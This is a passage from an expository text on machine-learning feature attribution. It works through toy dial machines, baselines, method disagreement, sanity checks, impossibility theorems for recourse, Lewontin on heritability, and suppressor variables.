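The scores 1, ½ and ½ would also be correct for a different machine, y = a + ½b + ½c, which has no interaction between its dials and also displays 2 when every dial is at 1. Somebody who saw only the three scores could not tell the two machines apart.

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) deals with this by applying Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives b a credit of ½ · b · c. Because this credit is a function of the dials, the second pass can divide it among them. With every dial at 1, b's credit of 1/2 splits into 1/4 for b with itself and 1/4 for b with c. On the machine without the interaction, the whole 1/2 stays with b and the entry for b with c is zero.

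Butler and colleagues tested the method on a function of eight inputs whose interactions they had chosen. They trained a model on 500 noisy examples, and the pair scores recovered those interactions. When they applied the method to house prices in Taipei, the distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and the latitude appeared to act jointly. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six inputs to almost 50 million for the 10,000 pixels of a small image.

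### Compared with what?

Completeness requires the inputs' shares of credit to add up to a total that depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. But it isn't obvious what it means for a dial or a pixel to be absent.

| Baseline (a, b, c) | Display at the baseline | Credit to a, b and c |
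|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 2, 0, 0 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same credits in every row. The machine, the case and the total of 2 also stay the same, but b's credit is 1/2, 1 or 0 depending on the row. In the last row, b and c both move across their full range but get no credit, because their product is 1 at both the start and the end.

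Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, a condition that all three of these meet. They also say the baseline should contain no signal, and recommend a black image for object recognition. Sarpong and Commey think a black image is almost always the wrong baseline for images, because black is a colour like any other. Integrated Gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline it gives no credit to black pixels, even if the network recognised a black cat by its fur. Sarpong and Commey prefer a blurred or average image.

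The freedom to choose a baseline can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused loan applicant might want a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age would then get no credit, and the explanation would cover only things the applicant could change.

If no single baseline stands out, an analyst can average the scores over many. Averaging over all settings of our dials gives 1, 1/2 and 1/2 again. Another approach is to use the average output among real cases that share the known inputs' values. This avoids running the model on combinations that never occur, but, like Shapley effects, it can give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a function that ignores its first input and squares its second. In nearly every case the first input is 1 and the second is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. The output is then 25, about 22.5 above average.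 Learning that either input is 5 reveals that the other is too, so they split the difference equally and get about 11.25 each.

In a worse example, from medicine, they trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements. The model used only three, but the other seven still got credit. If a little random noise made every patient's measurements unique, all ten would get identical credit, because any one would be enough to identify the patient. Specialists disagree about which version of Shapley values to use, and Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes them at least name the version.

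### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attribution methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. This data scientist concluded that the prediction could be trusted only if the first explanation was right.

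But a conflict like this can occur without an error. Suppose b is at −0.5 and c is at 1 on the dial machine. The slope for b is 1, so turning b up would raise the display. Its credit against a baseline of zeros is −0.25, because setting b to −0.5 instead of 0 lowered the display.

Krishna and colleagues measured how common disagreement is by applying six methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether a defendant was at high risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. The methods generally disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on simpler models.

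On the defendants' data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the case, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures response and the second measures credit, a distinction Ancona and colleagues illustrated with two investments. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing measures of different things.

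That can't explain all of the disagreement between methods. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit weighted sums to variants of a case. Their rankings of image regions correlated at 0.90, but they agreed much less on the news articles. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that two methods score the same output and the same inputs, with the same baseline and enough samples, before concluding that they really disagree.

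Few practitioners seem to have a systematic way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people such explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that they didn't know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This might make the models easier to describe, but methods that agree can still share a bad baseline.

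### Scrambling the model

Some methods fail whatever their purpose. A method that scored each dial by how far someone had turned it would give the same scores for any machine, so the scores would contain no information about the machine. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, looked for this fault in methods that explain image classifiers by highlighting the important pixels.

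"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses two tests to check whether a map of each pixel's importance depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

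Maps from the plain gradient changed when the network's parameters were randomized, and so did maps from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient calculation by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every parameter was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

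Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input, so the picture stays visible in their maps whatever the network does. People could still make out the bird after several layers of the network were scrambled, but the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Anyone who judged these maps by eye could easily mistake a scrambled network for a trained one.

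Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map of a random network may well highlight it too. They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, the network received two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to identify the object that belonged to a certain group. Maps of the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while maps of the random network highlighted both photographs. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this test equally well.

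So guided backpropagation's map can change with what the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method whose map never changed would be useless for finding faults in a model, but they worry that the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. The earlier result still matters to someone looking at a map of an ordinary photograph, because a sensible-looking map may not indicate whether the network has learned anything.

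Other tests check stability by altering an input slightly and marking a method down if its scores change a lot. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that this can penalize the method for a weakness of the model. In their example, a network misclassified about half of the images altered with slight noise, even though they remained close to the originals. If the output changes, the explanation should change too. They propose comparing scores only between inputs that are close together and produce nearly the same output, and they train a second network to generate such inputs.

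This test is fairer, but it can still penalise a correct answer. For example, a machine might display the larger of two inputs, b and c. When b is 0.51 and c is 0.50, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to b. When the two values are swapped, it gives all the credit to c, although the inputs have barely changed and the display still reads 0.51. The scores jump because the display now depends on c instead of b.

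Sarpong and Commey respond to these difficulties with a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. It covers the exact output, what counts as an input, the baseline, the meaning of a "missing" input, the number of samples, and the results of at least one randomisation test and one stability test. By this standard, "b scored 1/2" only counts as a finding if the reader also knows that the score came from Integrated Gradients, with every dial at 1 and a baseline of zeros. Ideally, the reader would also know that b would have scored 0 if all three dials had started at −1.

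## Does a weight tell you what happens if the input changes?

When the three-dial machine, y = a + b · c, is set to a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, it displays 1. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give all the credit to a. Yet turning b up to 0.5 raises the display to 1.5. Someone who wanted a higher reading and trusted the scores would try to turn up a, which is already at its maximum, and ignore b, the only dial that could raise the reading.

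Both methods compare each input's actual value with its baseline. Here the two are equal for b, so b scores 0. If the machine were y = a + 100 · b · c, b would still score 0, although the same half-turn of b would raise the display by 50. Averaging the scores over baselines from the dials' full range also gives b a score of 0, because the positive and negative comparisons cancel. The original machine's plain gradient, which is 1, 1 and 0, gets b right.

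Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from the question of how a prediction would change if somebody intervened on an input. They say that confusing the two is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. Geneticists argued about a similar confusion half a century ago.

### Bricks and mortar

A trait's heritability is the share of its variance in a population that is associated with genetic differences, much like a Sobol index for genes. Some scientists took high heritability to mean that changing people's surroundings would have little effect on the trait. This interpretation became politically charged after the psychologist Arthur Jensen applied heritability to IQ in 1969. Richard Lewontin attacked this interpretation in his 1974 paper *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted in 2006).

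Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be a ridiculous way to divide the credit. Shapley's rule would credit each man with half the wall, which might be a fair way to pay them. But the builder could not use that split to decide whether to hire another mixer or another bricklayer, because that depends on which man keeps the other waiting.

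Geneticists had turned to the variation across a population because nobody can say how many inches of one person's height came from genes. Lewontin objects that analyzing this variation answers a different question. Suppose dial c on our machine stands for an environment that happens to be 1 for everybody. The machine then behaves like y = a + b, so a and b account for all the variance and c for none. Yet changing c to −1 would reverse the effect of b for everybody. In the same way, a trait can have a heritability of 100% and still respond to a change in the environment. Lewontin points out that otherwise inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable.

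Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variation, as fixing b at 1 does on the dial machine. Lewontin argues that to predict the result of a change, we need the "norm of reaction", a table showing the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. Such tables were rare, but Dobzhansky and Spassky recorded how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. In many cases, larvae with one chromosome survived better than larvae with another at one temperature but worse at the next. For complex human traits, nobody can test the same genotype in a range of environments.

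The exception is when the effects of genes and environment simply add up. A given change in the environment then has the same effect on every genotype, so the make-up of the population no longer matters. Lewontin thought researchers assumed such additivity far too readily.

Lewontin did accept that dividing up the variance can help predict how quickly selection will change a population, if the analyst separates out the additive part of the genetic variance. Breeders rely on this. If they choose parent plants 10 cm taller than average, and the additive share is 0.4, they expect the offspring to be about 4 cm taller than average. This is also a what-if question, but it concerns the same population in the same environments, and the additive share is suited to predicting this kind of change.

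A broader defence is that shares of variance describe populations, not individuals. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population than another, even though it makes no sense to ask which factor is responsible for more in a single organism. But he argues that analysis of variance is a poor way to measure this, and proposes a replacement. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring statistical effects with measurable factors. In Taylor's view, this hides how hard it is to identify the genetic and environmental factors behind differences between varieties and locations. Neither criticism justifies the inference that Lewontin attacked, from a small share of the variance to a small effect of intervening.

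### Two machines with the same score

Lewontin wrote about shares of variance. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a related result about credit for a single output. They treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user must choose between two rival statements about how a model behaves near a particular case, such as "raising this input slightly raises the output" and "raising it slightly lowers the output". The user sees the attribution scores and can choose by any rule, including one that involves tossing a coin.

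Two numbers describe how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the probability that the user accepts the first statement when it is true, and specificity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models the user might be facing. Someone who ignores the scores and accepts the first statement 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem says that if the attribution method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are, no rule can do better than this kind of guessing:

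specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the question concerns only the model's behaviour within some neighbourhood of the case, while the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood. The second, which neural networks easily meet, is that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere.

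We can see why the theorem holds by comparing two machines, each with a single dial, x, set to 0.5 and with a baseline of 0. Machine A displays x. Machine B's display rises from 0 to 0.6 as the dial goes from 0 to 0.4, then falls by 0.1 for every further 0.1 on the dial. Both machines display 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the current setting, so completeness requires a score of 0.5 for the dial on each machine. But turning the dial up to 0.6 raises A's display to 0.6 and lowers B's to 0.4.

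Suppose that a user who sees a score of 0.5 accepts "raising it raises the output" with probability p. Both machines give the same score, so p is the same for both. The sensitivity is at most p because of machine A, and the specificity is at most 1 − p because of machine B. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which proves the theorem.

The score can also take any other value. If we bend A's curve between 0 and 0.4 so that it starts at 3 instead of 0, the dial's score becomes 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, although the machine behaves exactly as before from 0.4 upwards. The same trick works with many inputs. When a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, a complete and linear method gives input j

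fⱼ(xⱼ) − (the average of fⱼ over the baseline).

The score for input j depends on the value of fⱼ at the case and its values across the baseline, but not on its slope at the case. We can therefore produce any list of scores by changing each fⱼ far from the case, without altering what the model does nearby.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two tasks. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would get a refused applicant a better decision. The other is checking for spurious features, which are inputs the model should not be using. In both tasks, the user wants to know what would happen if an input changed, and may not be able to tell from the scores.

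### How small is a small change?

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it does answer questions about sufficiently small changes. Calculus explains why. If the slope never changes by more than M for each unit that the input moves, then

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − δ · slope| ≤ M · δ² / 2.

The gradient therefore gets the direction right for any step smaller than 2 · |slope| / M. On the dial machine, the slope for b stays the same however far we turn b, so the gradient is exact if only b moves. It fails when two dials move together. With b and c both at 0, both slopes are 0, but turning both dials to 1 raises the display by 1.

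The bound is useful only if you know M, and you can't get M from the gradient. Take y = x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x). Its graph looks like a straight line, and raising x by 0.1 always raises y by about 0.1. But the sine term adds tiny, steep ripples, so the slope varies between −9 and 11. At many points the gradient is negative, even though every increase in x that is big enough to matter raises y.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turned this worry into a general theory in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows, and keep those that match its output for the case. They then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. They count the explanation as informative if this second step leaves a less varied set of functions, and they measure variety by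 how well the functions in a set can fit randomly assigned labels.

If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient is as informative as it could be, because the output and the gradient together determine the whole function. The gradient is not informative at all if the model could have small ripples, or if the user knows only that the model is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere. It is informative if the user also knows that the slopes and the curvature are small. Similarly, SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees in general, but informative about trees that are only a few questions deep.

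This standard is demanding because it concerns what the user learns about the whole function, so a gradient that correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change can still count as uninformative. According to Günther and colleagues, the user also needs some assurance about how far the explanation holds. A developer could provide it by showing that the model is simple, or that the explanation stays the same throughout a stated region around the case.

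### Are misleading models rare?

Machine B was built to mislead. The theorem guarantees only that any rule for reading the scores fails on some models, and training might rarely produce such models. If so, a user could do much better than guessing on the models people actually use.

The failures occur even with simple functions. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a family of polynomials in which the sign of the score is misleading at least a quarter of the time. To see how this can happen, let y = x − x², with x from 0 to 1 and a baseline of 0. The score for x is positive between those endpoints, but raising x lowers y once x is above 0.5, so the sign is misleading over half the range.

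They also ran experiments on eight datasets, some of tables and some of images, and the results differed between the two kinds. So we can't predict from the theorem alone how badly a method will do on a particular model.

US lenders have to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and many list the inputs with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained models on three public sets of loan data and listed up to four top-scoring inputs for each refused applicant. They checked whether changing any one of those inputs could have led to approval. The table shows the results for logistic regression, as percentages of refused applicants.

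| Loan data | Changing one input could lead to approval | LIME lists such an input | SHAP lists such an input | SHAP does so if limited to changeable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 41.0 | 7.3 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| German credit | 74.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| Give Me Credit | 72.4 | 34.5 | 53.2 | 66.9 |

On the FICO data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no input that could have changed the decision on its own. Many of these lists could not have contained one, because 36.8% of the refused applicants needed to change at least two inputs together and 22.2% would have been refused whatever they did. Among the applicants who could have reversed the decision by changing a single input, SHAP listed such an input for about 55% and LIME for about 18%.

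The German data gave the worst result. A single change could have helped nearly three-quarters of the refused applicants, but SHAP did not list a useful one for any of them. This was partly because people could change only 9 of the 36 inputs, which SHAP does not account for. Restricting the list to those nine helped, but the list still had no useful change for more than half of the applicants who had a way to get approval.

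Cheon and colleagues required the change to be large enough to reverse the decision, which is a stricter test than whether a score points in the right direction. Their results are still good evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models, because logistic regression is about as simple as lending models get.

### The exemption for linear models

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and rejects anyone whose total falls below a threshold. The theorem isn't supposed to apply to linear models, because changing a straight line's slope far from the case also changes its slope at the case. The lists' poor results therefore need another explanation.

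In a linear model, an input's score is its slope multiplied by its difference from the baseline. Let y = 2x, with x at 0.2 and a baseline of 0.5. The score is 2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.6, although raising x would raise y. A user who knows the baseline can divide the score by the difference, −0.3, to recover the slope of 2 and predict the effect of any change. Without the baseline, the user can't tell whether raising x would raise or lower y. If x is at the baseline, as b was at the start of this section, the score is 0 and the user can't recover the slope from it.

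So you can get the answer from a linear model's scores, but only if you know that the model is linear, know the baseline, and do the division. A list of the four highest scores leaves out all of this, as well as how far the applicant is from the threshold and how much each input can realistically change.

If a model is curved but has no interactions, an input's score equals the amount the output would fall if that input went back to its baseline value, but doesn't give the effect of any other change. With interactions, the score can be wrong even for the return to baseline. For example, when all three dials are at 1, b scores 1/2, but resetting b to 0 lowers the display by 1.

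For models that are nearly linear, the scores should be nearly as good as for linear ones. Taimeskhanov and Garreau put a limit on the error. When all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the part of the scores not explained by slope times distance is no larger than

L · d · M / 2,

where M measures the model's greatest curvature, d is the number of inputs, and L is a constant for how strongly the attribution method reacts to changes in the model. The limit is zero for a linear model. It grows with the number of inputs, so it guarantees little for an image classifier with thousands of pixels unless the curvature is tiny.

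You can read the slopes of a linear model directly, so an exemption that covers only linear models isn't very useful. The blog post *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) makes this complaint in its title. The post is about a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, who also worked on the theory of informative explanations.

### Running the model

To find out what happens when b goes up to 0.5, you can turn it up to 0.5 and read the display. Based on their theorems, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly, and point out that running the model repeatedly can then do better than many complicated attribution methods.

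Cheon and colleagues built a score on this principle, called responsiveness. An input's responsiveness is the share of its possible changes that would lead to approval. In their example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Finding a guarantor would be enough on its own, so that input scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

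When an input has too many possible values to try them all, the analyst can try a random sample. If a share q of the possible changes would work, the chance that n random tries all fail is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Cheon and colleagues tried 500 changes for each input. If at least 1% of possible changes worked, the chance of missing them all would be less than 0.7%. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the model, whereas the gradient is reliable only if the model is smooth enough.

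Running the model also revealed behaviour that no single weight could describe. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit, and the model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. It would have approved another, who earned 4,100 a month, only if they earned at least 581 less. This experiment used a more flexible model built from many decision trees. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained even one input that could reverse the decision by moving in the direction people would expect, and that would do so at every value past some threshold.

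Lists based on responsiveness contain, by construction, only inputs that can reverse the decision, but this doesn't show that applicants would do better with them. Applicants also can't tell from a responsiveness of 2/3 which changes work, so Cheon and colleagues suggest giving the thresholds as well.

The main difficulty is testing combinations of changes. With 20 inputs and ten possible new values for each, trying each change on its own takes 200 runs. Trying every pair of changes takes 19,000 more, and larger groups soon become impractical. An analyst who tests a bank's model one input at a time can miss combinations that matter, as the student at the dial machine did. Cheon and colleagues note that when every input has a responsiveness of 0, either the decision is fixed or the applicant needs to change several inputs together, and that the lender should find out which.

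Attributions could still help in choosing which inputs to change, especially with images, which have too many pixels to test one by one. A high score is then a reason to run an experiment, which shows what happens when the input changes.

### Weights made to answer a question

Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that even scores designed for what-if questions are limited, because in general no single method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. They call a method recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a change that would help the user, whenever there is one. A robust method is one whose scores don't change much when the input changes slightly.

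Suppose a program approves anyone whose x is below −0.5 or above 0.5, and applicants can move x by slightly more than 0.6. Someone at 0.2 can only get approval by moving up, and someone at −0.2 only by moving down. A score that shows applicants which way to move must be positive for the first person and negative for the second. If the score changes smoothly between them, it must be zero at some point, and an applicant there would get no direction even though approval is within reach. One solution is to give some applicants more than one set of scores, so that a person at 0 would learn that both directions work.

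*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues by training its scores for a particular task. The method ranks the internal parts of a language model. At each training step, it leaves a randomly chosen number of top-ranked parts mostly unchanged and largely replaces the activity of the others with their activity on a different input. It then adjusts the ranking to improve the result on the analyst's chosen measure.

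Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply. First, only the order of the scores matters, so they don't have to add up to a particular total. Second, the method optimises directly for the task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for. The second reason is much stronger, because giving up completeness wouldn't by itself ensure that a ranking answers the user's question. After one step of the simplest kind of training, the scores are on average equivalent to a version of Integrated Gradients, so any advantage has to come from the training that follows.

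These scores still measure only what the analyst trained them to measure. A ranking of the parts a model needs to produce a certain answer doesn't show what would happen if someone doubled the activity of one of them. Retraining the underlying model raises a separate problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated, no complete ranking of them can both reflect each trained model and stay the same from one training run to the next.

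## Does a weight tell you what matters in the world?

Rerunning a bank's loan program with a higher income shows whether the program would approve the loan at that income. This tests only the program, so it doesn't show whether people with higher incomes are more likely to repay, or whether a pay rise would make a particular borrower more likely to repay.

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) distinguish "model audit", the study of a model's own behaviour, from "scientific inference", the use of a model to learn about the world. They argue that many disputes over explanation methods arise because people don't say which of these the user wants. An auditor may care how a model behaves on inputs that could never occur, while a scientist cares only about behaviour that reflects something real.

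### Two sensors

Suppose sensor 1 picks up a signal s mixed with noise d, and sensor 2 picks up the same noise alone:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

The best way to recover the signal is to subtract, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The two sensors get equally large weights, +1 and −1, although sensor 2 carries no information about the signal. An input like this, which improves a prediction without predicting anything by itself, is called a suppressor variable.

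The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In neuroimaging, s might be the brain's response to a task and d the heartbeat. Researchers often took a large weight on a sensor as a sign that the brain region under it was involved in the task. A surgeon who relied on such weights could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. In this example, the two non-zero weights show only that at least one of the sensors contains the signal.

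The useless sensor can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, a classifier uses two channels to distinguish two experimental conditions. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and channel 2 only 0.04, but the best combination, with a correlation of 0.92, gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Both weights are positive, so you can't spot the problem from their signs either.

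Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better if it compares each patient's pressure with what is normal at that age. The model therefore gives age a weight, although age is unrelated to the disease.

Hoffman had met the same problem in modelling judges, and illustrated it with a textbook case. One cue correlates 0.400 with the judgements, a second correlates 0.000 with them, and the cues correlate 0.707 with each other. The regression weights are

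β₁ = 0.400 / (1 − 0.707²) = 0.800

β₂ = −0.400 × 0.707 / (1 − 0.707²) = −0.566.

R² is 0.800 × 0.400 = 0.32, so Hoffman's relative weights, βᵢrᵢ / R², are 1 and 0. Hoffman preferred relative weights because the regression would give the second cue −0.566 even if the judge had never seen it. But the second cue would also get a relative weight of 0 if the judge had seen it and deliberately subtracted it in this proportion. A relative weight of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the cue made no difference, and leaving this one out of the regression would halve R² to 0.16.

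### From weights to patterns

A linear model's weights show how to combine the sensors to recover the signal. Neuroscientists usually want to know the reverse, how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed how to calculate this from the model. Write each sensor's reading as

xⱼ = aⱼ · ŝ + a remainder,

where ŝ is the model's output and the remainder is uncorrelated with it. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes the remainder and leaves

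aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ).

These numbers form the activation pattern. For a model with several outputs, the general formula is

A = Σₓ · W · Σₛ⁻¹,

where W contains the weights, Σₓ the covariances of the inputs and Σₛ those of the outputs. If the signal and noise are independent, the pattern for the two sensors is 1 and 0, as it should be. Weights can stand in for patterns when the inputs are uncorrelated and on a common scale, but Haufe and colleagues note that brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. Brain researchers have adopted the method as the "Haufe transformation". *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, uses it to interpret models that predict behaviour from connections in the brain.

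With ordinary regression, though, the remedy discards all information about how the model combines its inputs. The pattern is proportional to each input's covariance with the target, which anyone could calculate without fitting a model.

### Which methods give credit to a suppressor?

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) proposed that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They worked out the best possible classifier for a version of the two-sensor problem in which the sensors' noise is only partly correlated, then derived the score that each of a range of methods gives the suppressor.

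The simpler version above shows the same split. In the table, signal and noise are independent and follow bell curves centered on 0, with variances of 1 and 4. Scores for a single case use a signal of 1 and noise of 3, so the sensors read 4 and 3 and the model's output is 1.

| Method | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zeros | 4 | −3 |
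| SHAP, ignoring the correlation between the sensors | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP, allowing for the correlation | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Permutation importance (rise in average squared error) | 10 | 8 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Hoffman's relative weight | 1 | 0 |
| Sobol's first-order index | 0.2 | 0 |

Wilming and colleagues found that LIME also assigns importance to the suppressor, as do partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one input changes. Counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that would flip a decision, include a change to the suppressor. Looking only at the highest scores doesn't solve the problem, because in one of their cases the suppressor's weight is 0.90 and the informative input's is 0.42.

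The methods that give the suppressor zero measure how the output varies with one input when nothing is known about the others. One of them, FIRM, is the square root of the variance that Sobol's first-order index measures. These methods therefore miss interactions, as that index does, and would give zero to dials b and c on the three-dial machine. Wilming and colleagues leave interactions to future work. According to Haufe and colleagues, two newer methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend activation patterns to non-linear models and have improved results in benchmarks.

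It is unclear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many methods assigned importance to suppressors in simulations, but describes the practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. Real suppressors also probably have some relation to the target, in which case the correct score is no longer obvious.

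### But the model does use it

An engineer might reply that sensor 2 is important because the predictions get much worse if it breaks, and the permutation score of 8 measures that effect. Wilming and colleagues complain that methods that assign importance to suppressors will pass tests that delete high-scoring inputs. This is a fault in the tests only if the user wanted to learn about the signal.

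Haufe, Wilming and colleagues accept part of this reply. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses, including suppressors. A regulator checking a hiring model needs to know what the model uses an input for. If the model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another input, such as a biased test score. The two-sensor model removes noise in the same way. Its weight of −1 on sensor 2 cancels the noise, so the output would vary with the noise if that sensor were removed. A weight on a protected attribute is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which use the model is making of the attribute.

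Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, distinguish the questions a doctor who has measured several biomarkers might ask about one of them: whether it is associated with the disease, whether it improves the prediction when all the others are known, or whether some particular group of others could replace it. No single score can be used to answer more than one of these questions. Sensor 2 has no association with the signal by itself, but is indispensable once sensor 1 is known.

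### When inputs move together

Calculating Shapley values for correlated inputs means either breaking the correlation, which can create impossible cases, or keeping it, which can credit inputs the model ignores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither choice is right in general. Breaking the correlation gives scores that are true to the model, while keeping it makes them true to the data.

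Ewald and colleagues give an extreme example of what can go wrong when shuffling breaks the correlation between inputs. Two inputs are always identical, the model computes x₁ − x₂, and the target is unrelated to either. The model outputs 0 in every real case. Shuffling x₁ creates cases where the inputs differ, and if all the variables have a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 3. The permutation importance of x₁ is therefore 2, even though x₁ never affects a real prediction.

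Chen and colleagues had the opposite problem with a model that predicted death within five years. When they kept the correlations, body mass index received credit although it wasn't one of the model's inputs, just as unused measurements did in Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model. This would mislead someone trying to change the model's output, but it could help an auditor, because a model may rely on a stand-in for something its developers left out on purpose. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, where a neighbourhood stands in for race. The same paper argues that both approaches are seriously flawed, partly because keeping the correlations requires another model of how the inputs are related.

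Chen and colleagues tested their advice on two tasks. In the first, they ranked each loan applicant's inputs by both versions of the scores, then set the top-ranked inputs to their average values one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the scores computed by breaking the correlations between inputs. This is almost true by definition, because in a linear model those scores measure exactly these changes.

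The second task is more informative because its right answer was set independently of the model. The researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They trained a model to predict the response and ranked the genes by their scores. The version that kept the correlations found more of the 40 genes at every point in the ranking. A biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory would want this version, even though it credits some genes that the model doesn't use.

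*Semi-knockoffs* (2026), which develops a statistical test of whether an input adds information to the others, describes two other methods that avoid impossible cases. One replaces an input's value with another that is plausible given the rest of the case. The other retrains the model without the input and measures how much accuracy it loses. In Ewald and colleagues' example, both methods correctly give x₁ a score of 0 if x₁ and x₂ are identical. But they would also give 0 to each of two identical inputs that both predict the target perfectly, and someone who then removed both would lose all the information they provide.

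### Equally good models

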